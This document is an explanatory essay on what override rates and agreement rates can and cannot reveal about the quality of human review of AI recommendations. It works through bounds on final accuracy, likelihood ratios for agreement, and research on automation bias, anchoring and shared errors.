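# What Override Rates and Agreement Rates Can and Cannot Show About Human Oversight

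## What the two rates count and why they are used

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it, usually with the authority to change what it does. In one common form, the AI recommends a decision on a case and a person reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan, or a loan officer checks a recommendation to refuse a loan. The reviewer either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by rejecting or changing it. Rules such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, so managers, auditors and regulators have to judge whether an organisation's reviewers are doing any good.

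Two figures are usually available first. The *override rate* is the share of AI recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the final human decision matches the AI recommendation. Where a case has only two possible answers, such as grant or refuse, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate. With more options, the two rates can add up to more than 100%. For example, if a reviewer rewrites the grounds for a refusal but still refuses, the case counts as both an override and an agreement.

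Both rates are attractive because they are easy to collect. The software already records each click, and nobody has to know the right answer to a case to count it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, according to its *Human review* guidance. Researchers use similar counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to a different answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis object that neither count captures whether people were right to rely on the AI, because neither separates cases where the advice was correct from cases where it was wrong.

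### One log line and two stories

Suppose a monthly report states that reviewers overrode 3% of recommendations. That figure is equally consistent with two explanations. The system may be good, and the reviewers may have examined every case carefully and found little to correct. Or the reviewers may routinely click "approve" without examining the cases, and the 3% may consist of slips and odd cases that someone happened to notice.

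The AI company Anthropic makes a programming agent, Claude Code, that can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts and reject 3%. Anthropic grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it also takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. This second interpretation calls for some caution, because Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. As evidence of reflexive approval, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are clearly able to say no. But users may reject a plan that contains no error because they would prefer to do the job differently. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore suggests that many users approve commands by reflex,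 but doesn't prove it.

Reviews can also fail when reviewers are actively checking the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but they did not carry out the particular check that would have revealed a defect hidden in it. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal. A manager who adds reviewers' activity or stated confidence to the monthly report therefore still can't rule out that the reviews are failing.

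### The four possible outcomes

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which recommendations were right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) sorts every reviewed case into one of four cells, based on whether the recommendation was right or wrong and whether the reviewer accepted or overrode it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
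|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Right decision kept | False override | Not in the log |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Missed error | Caught error | Not in the log |
| **Total** | In the log | In the log | In the log |

An ordinary log fills in only the bottom row of the table. The four inner cells stay empty because the log does not record whether each recommendation was correct. If the organisation knew at the time which recommendations were wrong, it would not need a reviewer to find them. It sometimes finds out later, for example when a patient with a missed bleed comes back to the hospital, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

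Two further rates depend on those empty cells. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the *false override rate* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Researchers call accepting wrong recommendations *over-reliance* and rejecting right ones *under-reliance*. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. People can also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a survey of how much reviewers trust the system will not fill in the table.

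The following example shows how the rates differ. An AI system issues recommendations on 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. It is right in 950 cases and wrong in 50, but nobody in the organisation knows which 50. The reviewer overrides 30 recommendations, which gives the 3% override rate in the log. The two reviewers described below would both produce that rate.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
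|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 948 | 922 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 28 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 22 | 48 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 28 | 2 |
| **Override rate** | 3% | 3% |
| **Agreement rate** | 97% | 97% |
| **Catch rate** | 56% | 4% |
| **False override rate** | 0.2% | 2.9% |

The inattentive reviewer does about as well as someone who overrides 30 cases at random. The careful reviewer leaves 24 of the 1,000 decisions wrong (22 missed errors and 2 false overrides). The inattentive one leaves 76 wrong, which is worse than the 50 the AI would have got wrong with no reviewer. The 3% override rate limits how good or bad the final decisions can be, but these two reviewers show that the limits are wide.

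### What oversight is for

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. For a reviewer of single recommendations, *oversight quality* means how well the reviewer stops wrong recommendations without overriding right ones. The catch rate and false override rate together describe it. These rates are cruder than the paper's definition because they give a missed brain haemorrhage the same weight as any other missed error. They also leave out work done outside individual cases, such as a developer noticing that the system is getting worse over the months and retraining it.

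*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also treats reducing risk as the aim of oversight. It holds that an overseer must meet four conditions. Neither the override rate nor the agreement rate measures any of the four directly.

*Causal power* means that the person can change the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if colleagues disregard the reviewer's objections by default. An override in the log proves that the reviewer pressed a button, but not that the patient or applicant then received a different decision.

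*Epistemic access* means that the person understands the situation well enough, even if not perfectly, to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. A reviewer who has read a crucial document and one who lacks it can both press "accept", and their log entries will look the same.

Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Their example is someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The better the vehicles drive, the duller the job becomes, so a good system can make its overseer inattentive. This makes a low override rate hard to interpret, because good driving and inattention both push the rate down.

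The last condition, *fitting intentions*, is that the person has to want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. That person's high override rate might look healthy. They also mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. So a rise in overrides is no better a sign of quality than a fall.

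How an organisation treats overrides can also change the override rate. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a recommendation stand when they doubt they could explain their objection well. The log of reasons that the ICO asks for is valuable to an auditor, but requiring reviewers to write their reasons down may therefore reduce the number of overrides.

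### How a reviewer comes to agree

It matters when the reviewer sees the AI's answer. In *recommendation-first review* (researchers call it the concurrent design), the reviewer sees the answer together with the case. In *judgment-first review* (the sequential design), the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. Schoeffer and colleagues concentrate on recommendation-first review, partly because many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the reviewer sees the AI's answer. But of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used judgment-first review and only 4 used recommendation-first review (some used both). Much of the experimental evidence on reliance therefore comes from a procedure that many workplaces do not use.

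Suppose that, in recommendation-first review, an AI tool marks a head scan as showing no bleed and the radiologist accepts. She may have examined the scan closely enough that she would probably have noticed any bleed. This is *validation*, meaning agreement reached through a check that would probably have revealed an error in the recommendation. Or she may have signed without opening the scan, which is *deference*, adopting the recommendation without checking it. Deference can be sensible, for instance when the tool has an excellent record on similar scans and forty other patients are waiting. The log entry is "accepted" in both cases.

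Deference often results from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for some time, carelessness can become a habit.

The radiologist may also study the scan in good faith but, having read "no bleed", judge a faint shadow harmless when it would otherwise have worried her. This is *anchoring*, in which a value or answer seen first influences a later judgment. It is harder to detect from outside because she did check the scan and would truthfully say so, even though her check was weaker than it looked.

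The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and next asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

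Jason Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that "bias" is often the wrong word for people who move towards an AI's advice, because the AI's answer usually carries information about the case. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any effect it has on an estimate is a mistake. Collins compares following AI advice to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for and adjusting. In the example of the 1,000 cases, a reviewer who always moves towards the AI's answer moves towards the right one 950 times.

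Collins's argument is sound as a defence of the reviewer, but it is less reassuring to an organisation that employs her to find the other 50. He also identifies a difficulty in studying such reviewers from their decisions alone. An observer can often see only whether a person disagreed with the AI. Some people start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little, while others defer unless they notice a clear reason to object. A count of disagreements does not separate these two processes.

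## What an override rate alone allows you to conclude

An auditor who has only the log cannot tell the careful reviewer of the 1,000 cases from the inattentive one. But if she also knows the AI's accuracy, she can calculate the best and worst results consistent with the log. Schoeffer and colleagues derived this range for decisions with two options.

### How far final accuracy can vary

With two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision. It follows that:

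*final accuracy = AI accuracy + caught errors − false overrides*

All four quantities are shares of all cases. The log contains only the total number of overrides, so the range depends on how that total could split between caught errors and false overrides.

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten decisions. The AI is right in seven, and the reviewer accepts seven recommendations and overrides three. If she overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten final decisions are right. If she overrides only two, one or none of the wrong ones, final accuracy is 80%, 60% or 40%, although the agreement rate is still 70%. Accuracy falls by 20 points with each misplaced override because the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one and also accepts a wrong recommendation.

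Their Proposition 1 gives the general rule. In the table, *p* is the AI's accuracy and *A* is the agreement rate. The rule holds if the AI does better than a coin toss and there are enough cases to ignore rounding.

| Agreement rate | Lowest final accuracy | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *A* above *p* | *p* + *A* − 100% | 100% + *p* − *A* |
| *A* above 100% − *p*, up to *p* | *p* + *A* − 100% | 100% − *p* + *A* |
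| *A* at or below 100% − *p* | 100% − *p* − *A* | 100% − *p* + *A* |

In the top row, the reviewer overrides less often than the AI errs. Final accuracy can range from the AI's accuracy minus the override rate, if every override is false, to the AI's accuracy plus the override rate, if every override catches an error.

In the middle row, the reviewer usually overrides the AI more often than it errs. Even if she catches every error, she then also overrides some correct recommendations, which keeps the maximum below 100%. In the bottom row, the reviewer rejects nearly every recommendation, so her result depends on whether the few she accepts are right.

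### Thirty overrides in a thousand cases

In the running example the AI is 95% accurate and the agreement rate is 97%, so the top row applies. Final accuracy lies between 92% and 98%.

| What the reviewer does | Caught errors | False overrides | Wrong final decisions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 30 wrong recommendations | 30 | 0 | 20 | 98% |
| Overrides nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
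| Overrides 30 at random (average) | 1.5 | 28.5 | 77 | 92.3% |
| Overrides 30 right recommendations | 0 | 30 | 80 | 92% |

Random overriding comes out close to the worst case because there are so few errors to hit. Proposition 3 gives the expected result for any reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones:

*expected final accuracy = A × p + (100% − A) × (100% − p)*

The first product is the share of cases in which she happens to accept a right recommendation, and the second is the share in which she happens to override a wrong one. Their sum changes linearly with the agreement rate. In the example, it rises from 5% for a reviewer who overrides everything to 95% for one who accepts everything.

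A reviewer who cannot spot errors therefore loses accuracy, on average, with each additional override, and would do best to approve everything. A manager could raise her accuracy by pressing her to agree more often, but she would be no better at finding errors. Review improves on the AI alone only if caught errors outnumber false overrides. The careful reviewer easily meets this condition, with 28 caught errors and 2 false overrides.

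In practice, reviewers' overrides can make decisions less accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw one type of explanation correctly overrode the AI in 4.1% of all cases and wrongly overrode it in 10.0%, while those who saw another type did so in 2.7% and 9.4%. Both groups ended about six points below the AI's own accuracy.

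According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people who work with government algorithms can often override them already, and most evidence suggests that this power does not improve outcomes. This matters for rules that treat the power to override as a safeguard.

In a small trial, someone who overrides at random can beat the AI by luck. In the ten-decision example, three random overrides have an 18.3% chance of doing so, because only two of them need to fall on the AI's three errors. In the running example, at least 16 of 30 random overrides would have to fall on errors, and the average is 1.5, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation for beating the AI.

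### Scoring a reviewer within the range

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score, *Q*, for the quality of a reviewer's reliance at a given agreement rate:

*Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)*

A *Q* of 0 means the worst result possible at that agreement rate, and 1 means the best. The careful reviewer reached 97.6% in a range from 92% to 98%, so her *Q* is 0.93. The inattentive reviewer reached 92.4% and scores 0.07.

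The score *Q* helps distinguish between changes that improve final accuracy equally. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine reviewers who accept half the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI but can't tell which are right. Half of their final decisions are correct. With one kind of explanation, they accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them right. With another, they accept 90% and override only correct recommendations. Final accuracy is 60% in both cases, but *Q* is 1 with the first explanation and 0 with the second.

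*Q* is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how often the reviewer overrides. When there are fewer overrides than AI errors, *Q* equals the share of overrides that were right (28 of 30 for the careful reviewer). In the middle row of the table above, it equals the catch rate.

*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the 2023 conference version of the analysis by Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, gives an example of the problem. With a 70% accurate AI, a reviewer who cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones scores 0.7 if she accepts 30% of them and 0.3 if she accepts 70%, even though her skill is the same in both cases.

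The AI's accuracy helps to set both ends of the range, so the later paper goes too far in describing *Q* as independent of that accuracy and therefore suitable for comparing studies. A reviewer who accepts 97% of recommendations at random scores 0.05 with a 95% accurate AI and 0.3 with a 70% accurate one. Anyone comparing two systems should also work out what random overriding would have scored on each. *Q* also requires the final accuracy, so nobody can calculate it from an ordinary log.

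### Why a high override rate is just as ambiguous

Suppose next month's report shows 200 overrides in 1,000 cases. The AI may have got worse, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner, and the reviewer may be correcting its errors. If the AI is now right in only 800 cases, final accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if the reviewer overrides only correct answers, to 100%, if the reviewer overrides only wrong ones. Overriding 200 cases at random would give 68% on average.

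Alternatively, the AI may be as good as before and the reviewer may distrust it. Raees and Papangelis note that people sometimes reject an algorithm's advice because they consider it inferior (*algorithm aversion*) or feel able to decide without it. If the AI is still right in 950 cases, at least 150 of the 200 overrides are false, and final accuracy lies between 75% and 85%.

In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 78.2% of the alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. That rate alone does not show whether they dismissed useless alerts or ignored good ones.

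If the AI's accuracy is known, a high enough override rate shows that the final decisions are less accurate than the AI's own recommendations. A 95% accurate AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, so a reviewer can correct at most 50. If she overrides more than 100 recommendations, she must introduce more errors than she corrects. The threshold is twice the AI's error rate, which is 60% for a 70% accurate AI and 20% for a 90% accurate one. A reviewer who underestimates the AI's accuracy can easily exceed it.

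### The rate can move while the reviewer stays the same

The careful reviewer catches 56% of wrong recommendations and overrides about 0.2% of right ones. If those two rates stay the same while the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 20%, her overrides rise from 30 to about 114 per 1,000 cases. If the error rate falls to 1%, she makes about 8. A manager who watched only the override rate might wrongly conclude that she had become obstructive in the first case and lazy in the second. The override rate can also change without any change to the AI if the mix of cases changes, for instance when a clinic starts sending harder scans.

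In practice, her two underlying rates may also shift. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people looked for a target that was rare in some blocks of items and common in others. When the target was more common, they missed a smaller share of targets and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

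Reviewing AI recommendations differs from searching for a target, but wrong recommendations are also rare in a good system. If reviewers respond to rarity as searchers do, improving the AI would lower the share of wrong recommendations they catch.

The burden of disagreeing also matters. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky's bail system in June 2011. Judges already received an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants rated low or moderate, but did not change how the ratings were calculated. Judges could override the recommendation with just a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

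Before the law, judges released 31% of these defendants without money bail, and Albright estimates that the law raised the share by 15 percentage points. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored, so some of the rise may have come from that requirement rather than the recommendation. But Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases, and attributes most of the effect to the recommendation.

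Albright's preferred explanation is blame. The economist told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that the legislature may now share the blame when a released defendant commits a crime or fails to appear. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, but it made agreeing with it safer for them. They still went against it in roughly half of the cases.

Rewards and effort can also change how many errors a reviewer lets through. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they could earn a bonus for doing the task well, and more often when the AI's explanations were harder to understand. A fall in overrides may therefore come from a heavier workload or a badly designed screen, even if the reviewers are as capable as before.

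### What the rate does establish

An override rate is much more informative when combined with a trustworthy estimate of the AI's error rate. If the AI made 50 errors and the reviewer overrode 30 recommendations, she accepted at least 20 wrong ones and caught at most 60% of the errors. If she overrode 70, at least 20 of the recommendations she overrode were correct. In each case, the minimum is the difference between the number of overrides and the number of AI errors.

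The override rate also puts an upper limit on how much reviewers could have changed accuracy. Thirty overrides in 1,000 cases can raise or lower accuracy by at most three percentage points. An organisation that reports a 0.1% override rate cannot claim that its reviewers correct a large share of decisions.

The range of possible final accuracy generally narrows as the AI improves. Across all agreement rates, the range is at most twice the AI's error rate: 60 percentage points for an AI that is 70% accurate, 10 points for 95% and 2 points for 99%. If the AI is perfect, every override is a mistake, so final accuracy equals the agreement rate. At a fixed override rate, the range starts to narrow only once the AI's error rate falls below the override rate.

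| AI accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Final accuracy with 30 overrides | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 87% to 93% | 0% to 30% |
| 95% | 50 | 92% to 98% | 0% to 60% |
| 97% | 30 | 94% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 96% to 98% | 0% to 100% |

In the last row, final accuracy is almost fixed, and it is below the AI's own 99%. Yet the reviewer may have caught all ten errors or none of them, so a narrow range shouldn't be taken as good news about oversight. If those errors include the most dangerous ones, the auditor most needs to know how many the reviewer caught, and she can't learn that from the override rate.

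### Where the calculation stops working

These results all depend on knowing the AI's accuracy on the cases under review. A supplier's test result may not carry over to a different hospital or year. If the AI in the running example were right in only 900 of the 1,000 cases, the reviewer's 30 overrides would leave at least 70 errors uncorrected, compared with the 20 the auditor calculated. If the auditor knows only that the AI is right more than half the time, then with a 3% override rate the final accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 100%.

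A longer log does not solve this. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a related limit for systems in which experts judge only the items that AI agents pass on to them. In its example, the agents pass on 200 of 1,000 papers and the experts accept 120. The agents may have found anywhere from 13% to all of the acceptable papers, because no expert has judged the other 800. This uncertainty remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. Without assumptions about the agents, it shrinks only if experts also judge some of the papers the agents left out.

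The model also applies only when there are exactly two options. With more than two, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so overriding an error does not guarantee a right decision. When the recommendation is an amount, such as the size of a loan, a reviewer can also move it part of the way towards a better figure, which a count of right and wrong overrides does not capture.

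Finally, accuracy weights all errors equally. Schoeffer and colleagues show that their approach also works with scores that penalise accepting a wrong recommendation more heavily than overriding a right one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures losses in payoffs instead of counting errors.

Measuring harm instead of accuracy can reverse the verdict on a reviewer. Suppose that missing a brain haemorrhage does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan. A radiologist overrides 200 of the AI's recommendations, correcting all 50 of its errors but also overriding 150 correct recommendations. Her final accuracy is 85%, ten points below the AI's, but her review reduces the harm from 500 units to 150.

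## How much a reviewer's agreement says about whether the AI was right

The calculations so far concern accuracy across many decisions, but a doctor has to act on one case. When the AI has marked a scan as clear and the radiologist has agreed, the doctor wants to know how much that agreement lowers the risk of sending a patient home with a bleed.

### Agreement as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. In the running example, the odds that a recommendation is right before anyone reviews it are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. If the reviewer then agrees, the odds should rise only if she agrees more readily with right recommendations than with wrong ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference:

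*likelihood ratio = chance of agreeing when the AI is right ÷ chance of agreeing when the AI is wrong*

Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

*odds that the AI is right after agreement = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

If a reviewer is four times as likely to agree when the AI is right as when it is wrong, the reviewer's agreement raises the odds that the AI is right from 19:1 to 76:1. If the reviewer is equally likely to agree in both cases, the odds stay at 19:1 and the agreement is not evidence that the AI is right.

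The ratio is the share of right recommendations a reviewer accepts (100% minus the false override rate) divided by the share of wrong ones they accept (100% minus the catch rate). The careful reviewer with 30 overrides accepted 99.8% of right recommendations and 44% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.3. Of the recommendations she accepted, 2.3% were wrong, compared with 5% before review. The inattentive reviewer's ratio is 1.01, and 4.9% of the accepted recommendations were wrong. Most reviewers accept nearly all right recommendations, so the ratio depends mainly on how often they accept wrong ones, which an ordinary log does not record.

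### Four reviewers of the same AI

Suppose four people review the same 95% accurate AI, again with two possible answers per case.

The *independent judge* decides each case without seeing the AI's answer, and she is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is right. She therefore agrees with 80% of its right answers. She also agrees with 20% of its wrong answers, because each case has only two options, so when she and the AI are both wrong, they have given the same answer.

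The *yielding judge* is just as able, but she sees the AI's answer and gives way in 75% of the cases where she would have disagreed. She accepts 95% of right answers (the 80% she would have accepted anyway, plus three quarters of the other 20%) and, by the same calculation, 80% of wrong answers.

The *deferring reviewer* accepts everything. The *checker* tests each recommendation against the case, and accepts 99% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

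| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Agreement rate | Likelihood ratio | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent judge** | 80% | 20% | 77% | 4 | 1.3% |
| **Yielding judge** | 95% | 80% | 94% | 1.19 | 4.2% |
| **Deferring reviewer** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| **Checker** | 99% | 20% | 95% | 4.95 | 1.1% |

The last column can be calculated from counts. In 1,000 cases, the independent judge accepts 760 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 1.3% of the 770 accepted answers are wrong.

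The yielding judge's and the checker's agreement rates differ by less than one percentage point, which could easily happen by chance in a month of 1,000 cases, so the two look the same in a log. But the yielding judge lets through 40 of the AI's 50 errors, while the checker lets through 10.

The independent judge has the lowest agreement rate, although her agreement is almost as informative as the checker's. She is still not a good choice to make the final decision. Only 40 of the 230 recommendations she overrides are wrong, and her final accuracy is 80%, compared with 98% for the checker.

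The share of wrong answers among those a reviewer accepts also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right in only 70% of cases, about 10% of the answers that the independent judge agreed with would be wrong. That is twice the share among the answers that the deferring reviewer accepts from the better AI. If an organisation finds few errors among its approved cases, the AI's accuracy may therefore be the only reason.

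### Following the AI and still adding evidence

Philosophers have studied the same problem in groups of human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should trust an opinion more because many experts share it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the guru is right, however many followers agree.

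Goldman uses the term *non-discriminating reflector* for someone who is just as likely to follow a guru on a false belief as on a true one. Even if such a person follows the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. Similarly, if a reviewer overrides 3% of an AI's recommendations at random, her overrides show that she sometimes disagrees, but her approvals are no better evidence that the AI was right than those of someone who approves everything.

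Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can count as evidence. The person may be an independent judge who reaches the belief by a separate route, like another eyewitness to the same event. Or the person may be a checker who starts from the first expert's reasons, looks for objections the expert never considered, and finds that none succeeds. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first can therefore still provide evidence that it is right, as long as her check would often have exposed a wrong answer.

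*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes Goldman's conclusion, arguing that agreement without independence can sometimes add evidence and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a related argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, with an example about students in a logic exam. If Chad copies Beth's answer only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is reliable.

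The same could be true of a radiologist who studies an AI tool's record and then decides to defer to it. An auditor who knows little about the tool can reasonably treat her decision as evidence that the tool is reliable in general. But once the auditor knows that the tool is right in 95% of cases, the radiologist's signature on a particular scan does not help to show whether the tool got that scan wrong. This fits Barnett's own account, in which agreement adds no weight if an observer could have predicted it with certainty.

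### One agreement rate and two unknowns

An agreement rate combines two quantities. Let *h* be the share of cases in which the reviewer would have agreed with the AI anyway, had she never seen its answer. Let *d* be the share of the remaining cases, the would-be disagreements, in which she gives way. Then:

*agreement = h + (1 − h) × d*

For the yielding judge, *h* is 0.77 and *d* is 0.75, so the formula gives 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.75, or about 0.94. The formula assumes that a reviewer never changes an answer that already matched the AI's.

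A log supplies only the left-hand side of the equation. An agreement rate of 92% fits both a reviewer with *h* = 0.92 and *d* = 0, who never gives way, and one with *h* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.80, who gives way in four out of five cases where she would otherwise disagree. The table shows what each combination implies if the reviewer's own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and she gives way equally often to right and wrong answers.

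| *h* | *d* | Reviewer's accuracy on her own | Likelihood ratio | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0 | 97% | 29 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 83% | 1.4 | 3.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 61% | 1.05 | 4.8% |

All three reviewers have an agreement rate of 92%, but agreement from the reviewer in the first row almost rules out an error, while agreement from the one in the last row hardly changes the odds of an error. A longer log would not separate *h* from *d*.

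Researchers therefore have to measure one of the two quantities directly. They can obtain *h* by asking people for their own answers before showing them the AI's. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, people's earlier judgments matched the AI in 62.5% of observations. Experiments can also estimate the AI's pull. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway towards the AI's advice.

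In practice *d* may differ between right and wrong recommendations, which a single figure does not show. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets containing 41,809 choices, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People judging alone disagreed with a right AI answer in 21% of all cases and with a wrong one in 13%, so *h* was about 0.66. When the AI's advice contradicted their own judgment, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, so *d* was about 0.29 overall.

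These people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right. Even so, their agreement became slightly weaker evidence that the AI was right. The figures from Berger and colleagues imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for people judging alone and about 1.5 for the same people after advice. Alone, they disagreed with 57% of the AI's wrong answers but only 27% of its right ones. After advice, they switched in a fifth of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and a third of those where it was right. Because they had disagreed with a larger share of the wrong answers, agreement still rose by more percentage points for wrong answers than for right ones.

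Their decisions still improved, from about 69% to about 74% accuracy on the same rounded figures. Deferring can be sensible for the person deciding, as Collins argued, but it can also make their agreement less useful to anyone who relies on it as a check. The ratios are rough because they come from averages across very different tasks.

### Errors that the reviewer and the AI share

The independent judge's ratio of 4 depends on her mistakes being unrelated to the AI's. If faint bleeds are hard for both her and the AI, she could still be right in 80% of all cases but make the same mistake as the AI on 30 of its 50 errors, instead of 10.

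Her agreement rate rises from 77% to 81%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.4. Of the answers she and the AI agree on, 3.7% are wrong, up from 1.3%. The AI has not influenced her, so *d* is still 0. An organisation that has eliminated anchoring may therefore still get little evidence from agreement.

A reviewer and an AI may make the same error because the case is difficult. They may also rely on the same faulty data, such as a patient history that a clerk filed under the wrong name, or on the same mistaken assumption. Barnett gives an artificial example in which people guess a chicken's sex by one of two methods, each right 90% of the time. One person judges the chicken female from its head movements, while millions judge it male from its strut. Nobody copied anyone else, but the millions all used the same method, so an onlooker should consider the two answers about equally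 likely.

The data from Berger and colleagues contain signs of shared errors. People judging alone were wrong in about 27% of the cases that the AI got right and about 43% of those it got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the two rates would have been equal. Some of the gap may come from combining easy tasks with hard ones.

Berger and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a second person, without help from the AI, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases.

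Adding a second AI opinion can create the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI's advice. Some participants also saw two separate AI assessments, one based on the car's photos and one on its specifications. Both came from the same model, so they could share its errors. The researchers chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which gave agreement a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

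The agreement swayed participants anyway. On cars where the assessments agreed, showing the assessments raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The likelihood ratio of the participants' own acceptance fell from about 1.13 to about 1.07, so a manager would have learned almost nothing from their acceptance in either condition. Only eight of the cars where the assessments agreed had wrong advice, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Mishra and colleagues say they cannot establish why visible agreement had this effect.

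Telling reviewers to think for themselves addresses only part of the problem. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that agreement is a better guide to the truth when experts are less directly influenced by each other's opinions. His proof compares two groups that are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true, and whose individual members are equally likely to accept it. If one group agrees more often overall, its extra agreement must be on false claims.

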